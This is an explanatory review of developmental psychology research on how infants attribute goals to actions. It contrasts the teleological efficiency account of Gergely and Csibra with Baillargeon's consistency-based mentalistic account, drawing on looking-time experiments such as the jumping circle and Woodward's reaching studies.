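# How infants attribute goals, and whether efficient action over varied paths is enough

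## What it is to attribute a goal, and how infants are tested

Goal attribution means treating an outcome as the purpose of a movement and expecting further behaviour to fit that purpose. Adults do this constantly. Someone who sees a neighbour walking towards a parked car with keys in hand expects the neighbour to step round a puddle on the way, and would be puzzled if the neighbour walked past the car. Since the mid-1990s, developmental psychologists have found signs of the same habit in infants well under a year old, sometimes when the infants were watching only a shape on a screen. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of this research by Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), defines goal attribution as forming an expectation or prediction about the target and nature of what another is doing or will do. This definition does not specify what the infant supposes is going on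 inside the other, if anything, or which features of a movement give rise to the expectation. Most of the disagreement in the field is about those features.

### One dot, four claims

In a short animation, a small dot moves across the screen towards a large dot on the other side of a wall. The small dot jumps over the wall and stops beside the large one. A viewer could make four claims about this, each stronger than the last.

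The weakest is that the dot moved along a certain path. A bouncing ball could have done as much.

Saying that the dot's goal was to reach the large dot is a stronger claim. If that was its goal, the dot jumped because the wall was in the way, and it should go straight across when the wall is gone. A viewer who had only memorised the path would expect another jump.

Saying that the small dot preferred the large dot means that it chose the large dot over something else it could have approached, such as a square. The animation contains no such alternative, so it provides no evidence of preference. Researchers disagree about whether infants distinguish goals from preferences. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, argue against a proposal that infants suspend a goal attribution whenever they don't know which of the available targets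 the agent prefers.

Finally, a viewer might say that the dot wanted to reach the large dot, which credits it with a state of mind. The adult idea of acting on a want is fairly demanding. According to Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, people judge that an agent did something intentionally to the extent that the outcome depended causally on how much the agent wanted it, in the usual way, through a decision. In their example, a king's advisers learn from a brain sensor that he would favour a bridge, and they build one without asking him. The king's wish caused the bridge, but not through a decision of his, so he did not build it intentionally.

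A viewer can predict the dot's next move without attributing mental states to it. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed an interpretation of this kind, the teleological stance, which relates an action, an outcome and the constraints of the situation. In *When shapes are more than shapes*, Torabian and Grossman (2023) match the goals, physical constraints and actions of the teleological stance to the desires, beliefs and intentions of a mentalistic interpretation. They also note that some psychologists count both as mentalistic. That disagreement is partly about the word "mentalistic", but there is also a substantive question about whether an infant who expects the dot to go straight has any notion of wanting.

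### A fixed end and variable means

The idea that we can recognize a goal when the end stays fixed and the means change is much older than infant research. William James gave it its best-known form in the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a magnet, which an observer might poetically call love. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never go round its edge, but Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon climbs it or finds another way. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed," James wrote, while the path can change without limit. He then compares air bubbles with a frog, each starting at the bottom of a vessel of water beneath an upturned jar. The bubbles get stuck under the jar, while the frog explores until it finds its way down and out round the rim. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reprints the passage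 from pages 6 and 7 of the first volume.

James used this contrast for a different purpose, to test whether a thing has a mind. He took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means as the mark of mentality. His own examples make that use somewhat doubtful. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot, and if an experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left. Some physiologists of the time concluded that the spinal cord was intelligent, an argument James reported without ruling on it. A reader who resists that conclusion can still say that the movement is for wiping off the acid, which is one reason to keep "had it as a goal" separate from "wanted it".

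Fritz Heider, who made the 1944 film of moving triangles with Marianne Simmel, observed in *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories* (1939) that any movement fits indefinitely many descriptions. A particle that passes through points a, b and c may be heading towards M, away from N, or towards a certain line at a right angle. To find out which, Heider proposed moving the particle to a new place, d, and seeing which way it goes. If it now turns towards M, then "towards M" was the relevant description. He found the same pattern in B. F. Skinner's account of a rat pressing a lever. A rat can press a lever with too many different movements to list, and the behaviour becomes lawful only when the psychologist describes it by its result.

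In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), Heider applied the idea to how ordinary people explain one another's behaviour. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, quote the book's distinction between personal causality, in which someone brings a thing about on purpose, and impersonal causality, in which "a wide range of environmental conditions will lead to a wide range of effects". A rolling stone, for example, ends up somewhere else if it is deflected. In purposive action, the result stays the same even when conditions vary. Heider called this equifinality, which Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, describe as the ability to achieve a goal by different means. On their reading of Heider, people see an action as intentional when its means are flexible, and as motivated when it persists towards its end.

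James's obstacle test and Heider's change of starting point can give different answers. Iron filings scattered round a magnet reach it from every side, and a filing moved elsewhere within range heads for the magnet again. Heider's 1939 procedure would therefore correctly identify the magnet as what the filing moves towards, but it would not distinguish the filing from Romeo. That requires an obstacle, such as a card placed between the filing and the magnet.

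### Four properties that can come apart

Theories of goal attribution differ in which property of behaviour they treat as the decisive evidence. There are four main candidates.

**Efficiency** relates an action to an outcome and a situation. An action is efficient if no other available action would have reached the same outcome with less distance, time or effort. In symbols, where c(a) is the amount action a takes, a is an efficient way to reach outcome g when c(a) ≤ c(b) for every available action b that also leads to g. An agent can display efficiency on a single occasion. The wall matters because it changes which actions are available, so a jump that may be the most efficient route with the wall there wastes effort without it. The efficiency principle, also called the principle of rational action, is the observer's assumption that agents act efficiently.

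**Equifinality** is reaching the same outcome by different paths on different occasions, so an observer has to see at least two paths to detect it. A lift that runs up a single shaft is efficient because it takes the shortest way to the top floor, but it lacks equifinality because it never takes another. James's frog would show equifinality but little efficiency. Put back at the bottom several times, it would get out by a different search each time, and few of those searches would follow the shortest path. The definition is also broad enough to include a marble that always settles at the bottom of a bowl when released from different points on the rim. Anyone who holds that equifinality is enough for a goal has to accept that the marble has one or add a condition. The obvious condition is James's, that the path should change to get round an obstacle.

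**Choice consistency** is repeatedly choosing the same object over an alternative. A hand that takes a ball rather than a teddy bear ten times in a row chooses consistently, even if it moves inefficiently by making a pointless loop through the air each time. A hen that walks straight to whichever grain is nearest moves efficiently but doesn't consistently choose one grain over another.

**Coherence** belongs to an agent's preferences as a whole. It usually requires transitivity, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Suppose the hand always takes the ball over the bear, the bear over a cup, and the cup over the ball. Each pairwise choice is consistent, but the three form a cycle, so the preferences are incoherent. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally, and pours from the closer pot, has coherent preferences without consistently choosing either drink.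 Coherence is standard in the mathematical theory of rational choice, but it is less clear that everyday observers assume it. Quillien and German, who model ordinary judgements of intention on expected utility (the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability), state that their account does not depend on how rational people take one another to be.

To find out which of these properties an observer needs to see before attributing a goal, researchers can vary one property and ask adults about what they saw. Pohl and colleagues did this with videos of robots that did not look human, testing equifinality and efficiency in separate experiments. Participants watched five short videos of a robot that displayed the property and five of a robot that did not, then rated both robots. Either property raised the ratings, as did cues to causality, learning and sensitivity to context. But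 the questionnaires covered agency, experience, animacy and intelligence, and a single cue tended to raise most of these ratings together. The results are therefore good evidence that people respond to each property, but only weak evidence about which ones goal attribution requires.

### Looking time

Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers mostly measure how long they look. The procedure has two phases. In the first, the infant sees one event repeatedly. In **habituation**, the repetitions continue until the infant's looking time drops to a preset level, often half of what it was at the start, so that all infants are about equally bored when the test begins. In **familiarisation**, every infant sees the same number of repetitions, regardless of how bored they are. In the second phase, the infant sees new events, and the researcher times how long the infant looks at each before turning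 away.

Researchers who interpret longer looking as surprise draw heavily on studies of how infants understand physical objects. Torabian and Grossman cite the finding that infants look significantly longer when a moving ball seems to pass through a wall than when the wall stops it. If infants look longer at events that cannot happen, they may also look longer at actions that make no sense. But surprise is an inference, because infants also look longer at things that are new, lively or hard to take in. They may even prefer what is familiar if the first phase was too short.

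Good designs test these explanations against each other. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe a task that Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998, in which infants habituated to a hand reaching for one of two objects. The experimenter then swapped the objects' positions. In the two test events, the hand reached for the same object in its new place or for the other object in the old place. An infant who had noticed only where the hand went should find the reach to the new place more novel, but infants looked longer at the reach along the old path to the other object.

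The jumping-dot experiment needs a control group. After watching the dot jump the wall, infants see two events with the wall gone. In one the dot jumps as before, and in the other it goes straight. If infants look longer at the jump, they may have expected the direct route, or they may just find jumps more fun to watch. So a second group first sees identical jumps with the wall off to one side, where it blocks nothing, and then the same two test events. If jumps are just more fun to watch, both groups should look longer at them. Only a difference between the groups would suggest that the wall affected what infants expected. Gergely and colleagues based their 1995 experiment on this logic.

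The groups have to be compared directly, because a clear preference in one group and an unclear one in the other may be the same preference measured with noise. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* reports such a comparison. Infants first saw a mechanical claw cause either a good or a bad outcome for an agent. The test then compared how long they looked when the claw went for a new goal with how long they looked when it took a new path. There was no reliable difference across all the infants together, but there was one between the groups (F(1,36) = 6.20, p < .05), which was the result the researchers were looking for. However, looking also depended on whether the targeted toy had been on the left or the right, and that effect was slightly larger (F(1,36) = 7.79). Many such factors influence infants' looking, and experimenters balance sides across infants so that these influences aren't mistaken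 for goal attribution.

### Gaze, pupils and the size of an effect

Looking time measures a reaction to an action that is already over, and an infant might find the action odd without having predicted anything. **Anticipatory gaze** is closer to a measure of prediction. A camera tracks the infant's eyes and records whether they reach the target before the hand does. The results depend heavily on the action. In one study that Robson and Kuhlmeier review, adults and 12-month-olds looked ahead to the container into which a person was about to put an object, but six-month-olds did not. In another, which used simple reaches, infants of six, eight and ten months looked ahead, but four-month-olds did not. In a third, which varied the shape of the hand, infants of six, eight and ten months anticipated better when the hand was open for a whole-hand grasp of a large ball than when it was a closed fist.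 Only the eight- and ten-month-olds showed this advantage for a pincer grip on a small ball, a grip that infants typically begin to use themselves at about eight months. A missing anticipatory look is hard to interpret, because the infant may have had the expectation but been too slow to look.

Researchers also measure **pupil size**. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort as well as in dim light, and they tend to widen at unexpected events. An eye tracker can record the change moment by moment, so researchers can see when in the action the response began. The events being compared have to match in brightness, because a difference in light would also change pupil size. Like a long look, a widened pupil shows that the infant reacted but not why, so researchers have to design the experiment to isolate the cause.

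Reports of such studies often use two statistics. An effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so d = 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data on one hypothesis divided by their probability on a rival, so a factor of 6 means the data are six times as probable on the first. The Bayes factor is particularly useful when infants show no difference between two events. With an ordinary significance test, researchers cannot tell whether the infants had no expectation or the study was too small to detect one, whereas a Bayes factor close to 1 shows that the data hardly favour either hypothesis.

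## The teleological view: an efficient action reveals its goal

Gergely and Csibra built their theory of goal attribution on the efficiency principle. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely (2003) describes how the principle connects the three parts of a teleological interpretation: the action, the outcome and the constraints of the situation. If the action is the most efficient way available to bring about the outcome, the observer takes the outcome as the goal and the action as a means to it. Gergely calls such an interpretation well-formed. If a more efficient way is available, the observer does not treat that outcome as the goal.

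This test relates the action, the goal and the situation, so an observer who knows two of them can work out something about the third. In the example of the small dot and the wall, an infant who knows the goal (touching the large dot) and the situation (no wall) can infer the action, a straight approach. If she sees the action and the situation but not how the movement ends, she can look for an outcome that would make the action efficient. If she sees the small dot jump on its way to the large dot while a screen hides the ground beneath the jump, she can infer that something behind the screen has to be jumped over.

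Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, argue that an observer needs a principle like this because inferring a goal from an action, or an action from a goal, is an inverse problem. The available information fits more than one answer, so the observer has to add an assumption. A friend who is going to make coffee could begin by planting a coffee plant in the garden or by designing a new machine. Either would eventually lead to coffee, but nobody expects it, and an observer who assumes efficiency can rule out both.

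The assumption of efficiency is more useful for predicting an action from a goal than for inferring a goal from an action. For a given goal and situation, usually only a few actions are the most efficient. But a ball rolling in a straight line is on the most efficient path to every point on that line, so an observer who has seen only the start of the movement can't tell where it will stop. A detour is more informative, because going round the end of a wall would be wasteful for any destination on the near side, and the observer can rule those destinations out.

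### The jumping circle

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) used the jumping-dot experiment to test whether 12-month-olds would infer a new action when the situation changed but the goal did not. The infants habituated to a small circle jumping over a rectangle to touch a large circle. Adults who saw the animation immediately described the jump as an efficient way of making contact. With the rectangle gone, the infants then saw the jump and the straight approach in random order.

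The infants looked significantly longer at the jump. The straight approach did not revive their interest, even though it was the newer movement. The control group had habituated to the same jump, but with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it was not in the way. These infants looked equally long at the two test events.

On the teleological view, the first group could take contact as the goal, because jumping was the most efficient way to achieve it while the rectangle blocked the path. They could then predict a straight approach once the path was clear. The control group had seen the circle take an inefficient route when a better one was open, so they had no well-formed interpretation with contact as its goal, and no grounds for predicting either approach. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports the same pattern in 9-month-olds,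 and Csibra later extended the finding to infants of six and a half months. The control group's equal looking is the weaker half of the evidence. The theory predicts it, but infants who had lost interest might also have looked equally long.

In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely argue against the simpler account that infants expect agents to take the shortest path but have no notion of a goal. A path can be shortest only relative to an endpoint. To judge that the jump was longer than necessary, an infant has to relate it to the large circle, and an infant who expects the movement to change so that it still ends at the large circle is already treating contact as the goal. They add that infants consider more than distance when judging efficiency. Infants treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and they do not necessarily favour a short path over a long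 detour if the short path requires the agent to squeeze through a narrow gap.

This reply works against the view that infants compare routes to an end point, but not against a cruder account on which infants expect moving things to go straight unless something solid is in the way. That expectation requires no end point. The control group provides some evidence against the cruder account, because these infants also saw a jump over nothing at test and did not look longer at it. But they had watched the circle jump with nothing in its way throughout habituation, which may have taught them to expect it to jump.

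### Hidden obstacles and unseen endings

The other two inferences are harder to explain as a preference for straight lines, because the infant must infer something she has not seen. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003) tested both in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*. In one experiment, a figure approached its goal by jumping while a screen hid the place it jumped over. Looking times indicated that 12-month-olds inferred an obstacle behind the screen.

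The other experiment hid the goal. A large ball followed a small moving ball until the small one slipped through a gap between two obstacles and left the screen. The large ball was too big for the gap, so it went round the obstacles before it also disappeared. Infants then saw the large ball either catch up with the small one and stop beside it, or carry on past and stop somewhere else. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when it carried on past, as if they had taken the movement for a chase. Wagner and Carey (2005) replicated and extended this result in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*.

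Nine-month-olds failed both tasks. This seems to be a problem for the theory, because infants of the same age had passed the jumping-circle test, and all three inferences are supposed to rely on the same principle. Csibra and colleagues suggest that the ability to infer what is out of sight develops between nine and 12 months, so the younger infants have the principle but can't yet apply it to things they can't see. However, younger infants would also be expected to fail if they had learned something narrower about visible walls and visible targets, so the failure does not favour the teleological reading.

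In *Inferring the Outcome of an Ongoing Novel Action at 13 Months*, Southgate and Csibra (2009) point out another problem with the chase experiment. The infants saw each ending several times, so they might have predicted nothing and worked out which ending made sense only after seeing it once or twice. Southgate and Csibra therefore showed 32 infants, who were about 13 months old, a single chase with one ending. A red ball slipped through gaps in barriers, and a larger blue ball followed it by going round them. After 20 seconds the red ball stopped at a barrier. The blue ball then stopped either next to it or at another point along the barrier. Half the infants saw the same movements without the barriers, so the blue ball's detours were pointless.

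With eight infants in each group, the average looking times at the ending were as follows.

| | Balls together at the end | Balls apart at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers present | 8.4 seconds | 14.9 seconds |
| No barriers | 12.6 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

The difference in the top row was statistically significant (p = .04), but the difference in the bottom row was not (p = .39). The key comparison, the interaction between barriers and ending, was also significant (F(1,28) = 4.98, p = .03). The groups were small and the significant p-values were not far below the usual threshold, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The design is stronger than the sample because the balls moved identically in both landscapes. Infants who noticed only that one ball's movements depended on the other's should therefore have reacted the same way with and without barriers.

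An infant could still have judged the ending only after seeing it. Southgate and Csibra think this unlikely, because she would have had to remember 20 seconds of uninterpreted movement by two balls in enough detail to check afterwards whether each detour was necessary.

Southgate and Csibra also suggest that 9-month-olds may lack the experience needed to guess that one ball is trying to catch another. An infant needs some prior experience of catching as an outcome, even if she has never seen it done this way. Alternatively, the flat shapes in the 2003 animations may have made the task harder for younger infants than a three-dimensional scene would have. They tested only one age group, so both ideas remain guesses.

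### Actions that infants cannot perform

Infants could also link actions to goals in two ways that don't depend on efficiency. They might learn from repeated observation that certain movements tend to produce certain effects, or they might use the processes that plan their own movements to work out what someone else's movement would lead to. Csibra and Gergely accept that both mechanisms exist, but they think an infant can't use the first to interpret an action she has never seen before, or the second to interpret one she couldn't perform.

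Infants seem to attribute goals to actions they cannot yet perform. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, list jumping over a barrier, climbing a hill and reaching over a barrier for an object behind it, all of which infants treat as directed at goals months or years before they can do them. They also raise a conceptual difficulty for the idea that infants learn about goals from their own actions. If an infant experiences only light, sound and movement when she acts, we still need to explain how she comes to understand her own actions as having goals.

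In *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008) showed infants hand actions, some of which no human body could carry out. The infants attributed goals to the impossible actions too, as long as these were physically efficient. Since nobody has ever performed such an action or watched another person do so, the researchers concluded that infants are unlikely to derive the notion of a goal directly from experience.

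The result also suggests that infants estimate effort only roughly. An accurate estimate for an arm movement would require a good deal of knowledge about joints and muscles. Csibra and Gergely propose that infants rely instead on the length of a path, the number of steps in a sequence, and the fact that solid things block one another. Infants correct their estimates as they learn what bodies can do. Until then, they will sometimes expect a person to make an impossible movement because it seems to take less effort. This is fairly good support for the theory, since an infant who relied on familiarity with human movement should not make this mistake. It does not show how much experience helps with ordinary actions.

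Interpreting an unfamiliar action matters for learning as well as prediction. In the 2007 paper, Csibra and Gergely describe watching someone in a kitchen operate an unfamiliar machine. An observer who knows that the goal is coffee can learn what the machine is for and how to use it. According to Gergely, 14-month-olds already consider whether an unusual action was efficient in the demonstrator's circumstances, and whether it would be efficient in their own, before they either imitate it or reach the same result another way.

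### One action with several outcomes

Every action has more than one effect. Someone who makes coffee also empties a jar, warms the kitchen and dirties a spoon, and an observer has to decide which effect was the goal. Csibra and Gergely imagine a friend who pours hot coffee from one cup into another, washes the first cup, pours the coffee back, washes the second, and repeats this several times. This looks senseless until the observer notices that the coffee is now cool enough to drink. Cooling the coffee explains every step, including the washing, because cold cups absorb heat. If the goal had been to get the coffee into a particular cup, nearly all of the work would have been wasted.

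*Minimal Cues of Possession Transfer Compel Infants to Ascribe the Goal of Giving* (Tatone, Hernik and Csibra, 2019) describes an animation with a similar ambiguity, made for 15-month-olds. The main character, a blue figure, had previously chosen one object, B, over another. It now moved along a narrow corridor towards B. Halfway along, object A was partly in its way, at the top of a slope. The figure bumped into A until A slid down the slope, then went on to B. This produced two outcomes: A had moved to a new place, and the figure had reached B.

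For half of the infants, A landed next to another object (the disposing condition). At test, A was on a side platform where it no longer blocked anything, and the blue figure either went straight towards B or turned off towards A. Thirteen of the 16 infants looked longer when it turned off. They seem to have treated pushing A as a way of getting to B that was no longer necessary. Efficiency favours this interpretation, because if the goal had been to push A down the slope, the rest of the trip along the corridor would have served no purpose. But the blue figure's earlier choice of B also favoured it, so the infants did not have to rely on efficiency alone.

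The other 16 infants saw the giving condition, in which A landed next to a red figure. They had earlier seen the red figure moving about, but now it stayed still. The blue figure moved exactly as before. This time, 12 of the 16 infants looked longer when it went straight towards B. Apparently, a possible recipient was enough for infants to take a side effect to be the goal. The researchers had expected these infants to consider both goals possible and show no preference.

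Because the reversal was a surprise, Tatone and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 new infants and made sure that the red figure had never shown interest in the object it received. The pattern held for 12 of 16 infants in the disposing condition and 11 of 16 in the giving condition. The evidence within the giving condition was weaker than before, with a significant difference in a rank-based test (p = .030) but not in the analysis of variance (p = .354). When the researchers combined the two experiments, the contrast between the conditions was strong (F(1,60) = 18.64, p < .001).

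Efficiency can't explain the reversal, because the blue figure's movements and the effort they required were the same in both conditions. Tatone and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that when effort doesn't show which of two outcomes is the goal, infants assume it is the one they think benefits the agent more, and that they expect a giver to benefit from being repaid later. The other is that infants have a ready-made template for giving, and once something fits it they ignore the rest of the scene. If so, they may have looked longer at the approach to B because the blue figure seemed to be fetching the wrong gift. On either explanation, efficiency narrows down the possible goals but doesn't always identify one. This limits the idea that an efficient action reveals its goal, though Gergely and Csibra can accept that limit.

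### Premack and Premack's objection

Premack and Premack (1997) think the 1995 experiment showed something interesting, but they dispute the published interpretation. In *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, they argue that rationality belongs to the adult conception of mind and plays no part in the infant's. On their account, an infant attributes a goal to a self-propelled object when it keeps heading for the same target, or moves with unusual frequency or intensity. The infant then expects the object to make appropriate adjustments, which they call motor competence. On this view, jumping when there is a wall and going straight when there isn't is an adjustment like turning right when the target turns right.

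Premack and Premack propose a test without a wall. A black ball repeatedly heads for a red ball, and then the experimenter moves the red ball. If infants look longer when the black ball keeps to its old direction than when it turns towards the red ball's new position, they have attributed a goal. Premack and Premack report, from unpublished data, that 11-month-olds expect the black ball to change direction.

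In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, a reply in the same journal, Gergely and Csibra (1997) argued that this test was open to lower-level interpretations, and that "appropriate" adjustment was a less precise restatement of their own principle. Both points seem right. Moving the target is Heider's procedure from 1939, and iron filings would pass the test by following a magnet when it moved. After the wall was gone, the old jump would still have taken the small circle to the large one, so jumping was inappropriate only in the sense that a more efficient route was available.

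The control group also favours Gergely and Csibra. Those infants repeatedly saw the small circle take the same path to the same target, which should have been enough for them to attribute a goal on Premack and Premack's account. Premack and Premack acknowledge the difficulty, writing that no theory predicts which trajectories will lead an infant to attribute a goal and that the question is empirical. But the efficiency principle does make a prediction in this case, and the looking times matched it.

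Premack and Premack argue, more persuasively, that if an agent had to be rational before anyone could attribute goals to it, there could be no irrational agents with goals, which is absurd. The answer, in the later theory's terms, is that efficiency is a condition on interpreting a single action, not on the agent. An observer can learn what someone wants in another way, such as from which of two objects they choose, and then notice that they are pursuing it inefficiently. Csibra and Gergely accept that infants use choices when an action provides no reliable information about efficiency. Hernik and Southgate also found that infants carry a goal over from an efficient action to a later choice.

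As Gergely and Csibra state it, the efficiency principle makes no allowance for waste. Premack and Premack imagine a ball that clears a wall by more than it needs to, another that flips twice on the way over, and a little man who walks to his target backwards. Taken literally, the principle rules out attributing a goal to the ball that flips, though an adult would easily see where it was going. Experiments have to measure how much waste infants tolerate.

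### Goals without minds

Premack and Premack were most scathing about the appeal to mental states. The 1995 paper took the term "intentional stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom it means explaining an agent's behaviour by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it. Premack and Premack replied that belief was gratuitous here, since most adjustments of movement follow automatically from perceiving that conditions have changed. The two sides soon agreed on this point, at least about what the experiment had shown. Gergely and Csibra had given a conference paper on teleological interpretation "without mental attribution" in April 1996, and their 1997 reply describes the teleological stance as a non-mentalistic precursor of the child's later theory of mind.

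Their 1998 paper has the fullest argument for the change. It begins with two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road: to get to the other side, and because it wanted to be on the other side. The first answer cites something that comes after the crossing, while the second cites something that comes before it and so looks like a causal explanation. A causal explanation has to identify a prior condition that produced the event, whereas a teleological explanation has to identify an outcome that makes the action reasonable in the circumstances. The answer about wanting is a hybrid, because people who hear it consider whether the want would make crossing the road sensible, not whether it produced the crossing.

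An infant watching the jumping circle can do this without attributing a desire to it. She has to represent the existing wall and the future contact between the circles, but she doesn't have to represent the circle as representing either of them. This is less demanding, which could explain why infants attribute goals so early, at an age when Csibra and Gergely knew of no evidence that infants understood mental states. They also had results from a study without cues of animacy, which counted against the idea that infants first understand human intentions and then extend this understanding to shapes.

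Csibra and Gergely admitted that their experiments could not rule out that infants attribute desires to the circle. They suggested testing autistic children, who have specific difficulty with tests of mental-state attribution. If seeing a goal is only an abbreviated way of attributing a desire, these children should also have trouble with the jumping circle. Csibra and Gergely predicted that they would pass, but nobody had run the study at the time.

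On their proposal, the child later comes to understand belief and desire by extending the system she already has. She adds fictional states of affairs, which she locates inside the agent and before the action. A fictional goal state becomes a desire, and a fictional constraint becomes a belief. They compare this with the step from real to complex numbers, which mathematicians took so that every real number would have a square root. Someone who knows about complex numbers can still treat 3 as just 3, and a child who understands belief can similarly ignore it whenever the agent's beliefs match reality.

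The child has two reasons to start attributing mental states. First, it lets her make sense of actions based on false beliefs. Someone who jumps because she wrongly thinks there is a wall in front of her is acting inefficiently in the real world, but efficiently in the world as she believes it to be. Second, it gives the child more ways to influence people. An observer limited to real states of affairs can change what an agent does only by physical means, such as blocking the way, while one who attributes beliefs and desires can also inform, promise or plead. The core reasoning stays the same. In their 2003 article, also called *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra describe the infant's principle as identical to the rationality principle of the mentalistic stance. However, interpreting goals is not the only route to understanding mental states. In *Teleological and referential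 understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) distinguishes the teleological interpretation of actions from a referential one, which applies to communicative actions.

In their question-and-answer chapter, Csibra and Gergely cite later work suggesting that even 7-month-olds attribute mental states to others based on what those others have been able to see. They no longer infer from the teleological stance that infants can't do this, and they state that evidence of teleological understanding leaves open whether an infant is attributing mental states. They still hold that attributing goals does not require attributing mental states. They think adults, too, normally explain and predict actions without appealing to mental states, and consider them only when there is good reason to think the agent is mistaken about the situation.

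## The consistency view: repeated choice reveals a lasting preference

Csibra and Gergely hold that an infant can see what an action is for without attributing a mental state to anyone. Renée Baillargeon, Yuyan Luo, Rose Scott and their collaborators start from the opposite position. According to Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), in *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy*, infants are born with a system that makes sense of agents by attributing mental states to them. An infant watching someone act infers what that person wants and knows, then predicts what they will do next by assuming that agents are rational.

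On this account, the assumption of rationality has two corollaries, efficiency and consistency. Efficiency means the same thing as it does for Gergely and Csibra. Consistency is the assumption that agents act in line with their mental states, which covers more than choosing the same object twice. Baillargeon and colleagues cite an experiment by Skerry and Spelke in which a circle jumped over an obstacle and reached its target. Eight- and ten-month-old infants reacted as if something was wrong when the circle then frowned and cried, but not when it smiled and bounced. The circle's route was efficient in both cases, but frowning and crying were inconsistent with having reached its goal.

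Baillargeon and colleagues also count the 2003 chase experiment as evidence for consistency. They argue that when the large ball caught up with the small one and carried on past it, infants saw an agent drop its goal for no reason. This reading is compatible with the efficiency reading, because every detour task depends on infants assuming that the agent's goal stays the same. An infant who thought the jumping circle might have lost interest in the large circle would have no reason to expect a straight approach once the wall was gone.

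Researchers disagree mainly about what an infant learns from seeing an agent repeatedly choose the same thing. Baillargeon and her collaborators think the infant learns what the agent likes.

### Two toys on a stage

The evidence begins with Woodward's 1998 experiments, in which an actor repeatedly grasped one of two toys before the toys changed places. In the first experiment, 9-month-olds looked longer when the actor then grasped the other toy than when she reached along a new path for the same one. In the second, 5-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern, and in the fourth, 6-month-olds showed the same pattern as the 9-month-olds.

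Infants might have behaved this way because the arm drew their attention to whichever toy it touched. To check, Woodward showed other infants a rod, about the size of the arm, touching the toy. The rod should draw attention to a toy about as well as an arm does, but these infants did not look longer when it touched the new one. Robson and Kuhlmeier report that the change of path interested them more. A grasping hand also hides part of the toy and so changes how it looks, but the third experiment provided evidence that this did not explain the result either. In the fourth, the inanimate object had digits that closed round the toy, and 6-month-olds still did not respond as they did to a hand.

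Woodward concluded that young infants reason differently about human action and the motion of objects. Baillargeon and colleagues go further. They interpret the infants as inferring that the actor liked the toy, since she always took it when she could have taken the other, and expecting her to keep acting on that preference.

Repeated contact by a human hand is not always enough for infants to attribute a preference. In Woodward's 1999 follow-up, the actor placed the back of her hand against one of the toys, and 9-month-olds looked equally at the two test events. Baillargeon and colleagues suggest that the infants couldn't tell what this odd gesture was meant to achieve. Consistent with this, Bíró and others had 12-month-olds take turns with an experimenter at lifting Velcro-covered blocks, using a Velcro band worn on the back of the hand. The infants then watched an agent with a similar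 band touch one of two objects in the same way, without lifting it, and they expected her to keep to the same object. They were three months older than Woodward's infants, so the training may not fully explain the different result.

Variations on the task give a better idea of what infants take the agent to like:

- Woodward and Sommerville put the two toys in separate containers, and the agent opened one container to get at her toy. After the toys had switched containers, 12-month-olds looked longer when she grasped the old container, which now held the wrong toy. If the toy had stood beside its container from the start, so that opening the container was pointless, they had no expectation.
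- Spaepen and Spelke showed 12-month-olds an agent who always chose a doll over a truck. When a different doll and a different truck replaced these, the infants expected her to choose the doll.
- From nine months, infants who have learned which object one person prefers form no expectation about what a second person will choose.

The first of these results shows the two corollaries working together, since the infants learned from the opening of the container only if it made sense to them. The third counts against the idea that infants learn only which toy gets picked up, because in that case it shouldn't matter who picks it up.

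Some evidence also suggests that infants predict the choice and don't merely react to it. Cannon and Woodward showed 11-month-olds a hand that moved across a screen and, just past the middle, turned to take one of two objects. The objects were then switched, and the hand stopped before the turn. The infants were more likely to look first from the hand to the object it had taken before than to the other one. Southgate and Begus showed 9-month-olds a hand at rest in front of a single object and recorded electrical activity over the sensorimotor cortex, a part of the brain involved in movement. The recordings showed more motor activity for an object the hand had previously chosen than for one it had passed over.

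### A box that chooses

Woodward's controls suggested that infants attribute goals to people and not to things. One possible explanation is that infants first learn about goals from people and only gradually extend the idea to other agents. Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, contrasted this view with the proposal that infants have a specialised reasoning system that responds to anything with the right features, such as the ability to move by itself. They tested 5-month-olds, then the youngest infants known to attribute goals to people. If the first view is right, infants this young should not yet attribute goals to a box.

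The infants first saw a box move back and forth in the middle of the display. Then two objects appeared, and the box approached one of them and stopped against it. At test, the infants looked longer when the box approached the other object, as Woodward's infants had done with the hand.

In another version, the researchers attached a long handle to the box that stuck out through the side wall of the apparatus. This time, the infants did not look longer when the box changed objects. Baillargeon and colleagues explain that the handle left it unclear whether the box controlled its own movement, so the infants did not treat it as an agent. They think infants look for signs of such control, and that the box without a handle had given one by changing what it did when the objects arrived. Woodward's rod had given no comparable sign, which would explain why the two sets of results differed.

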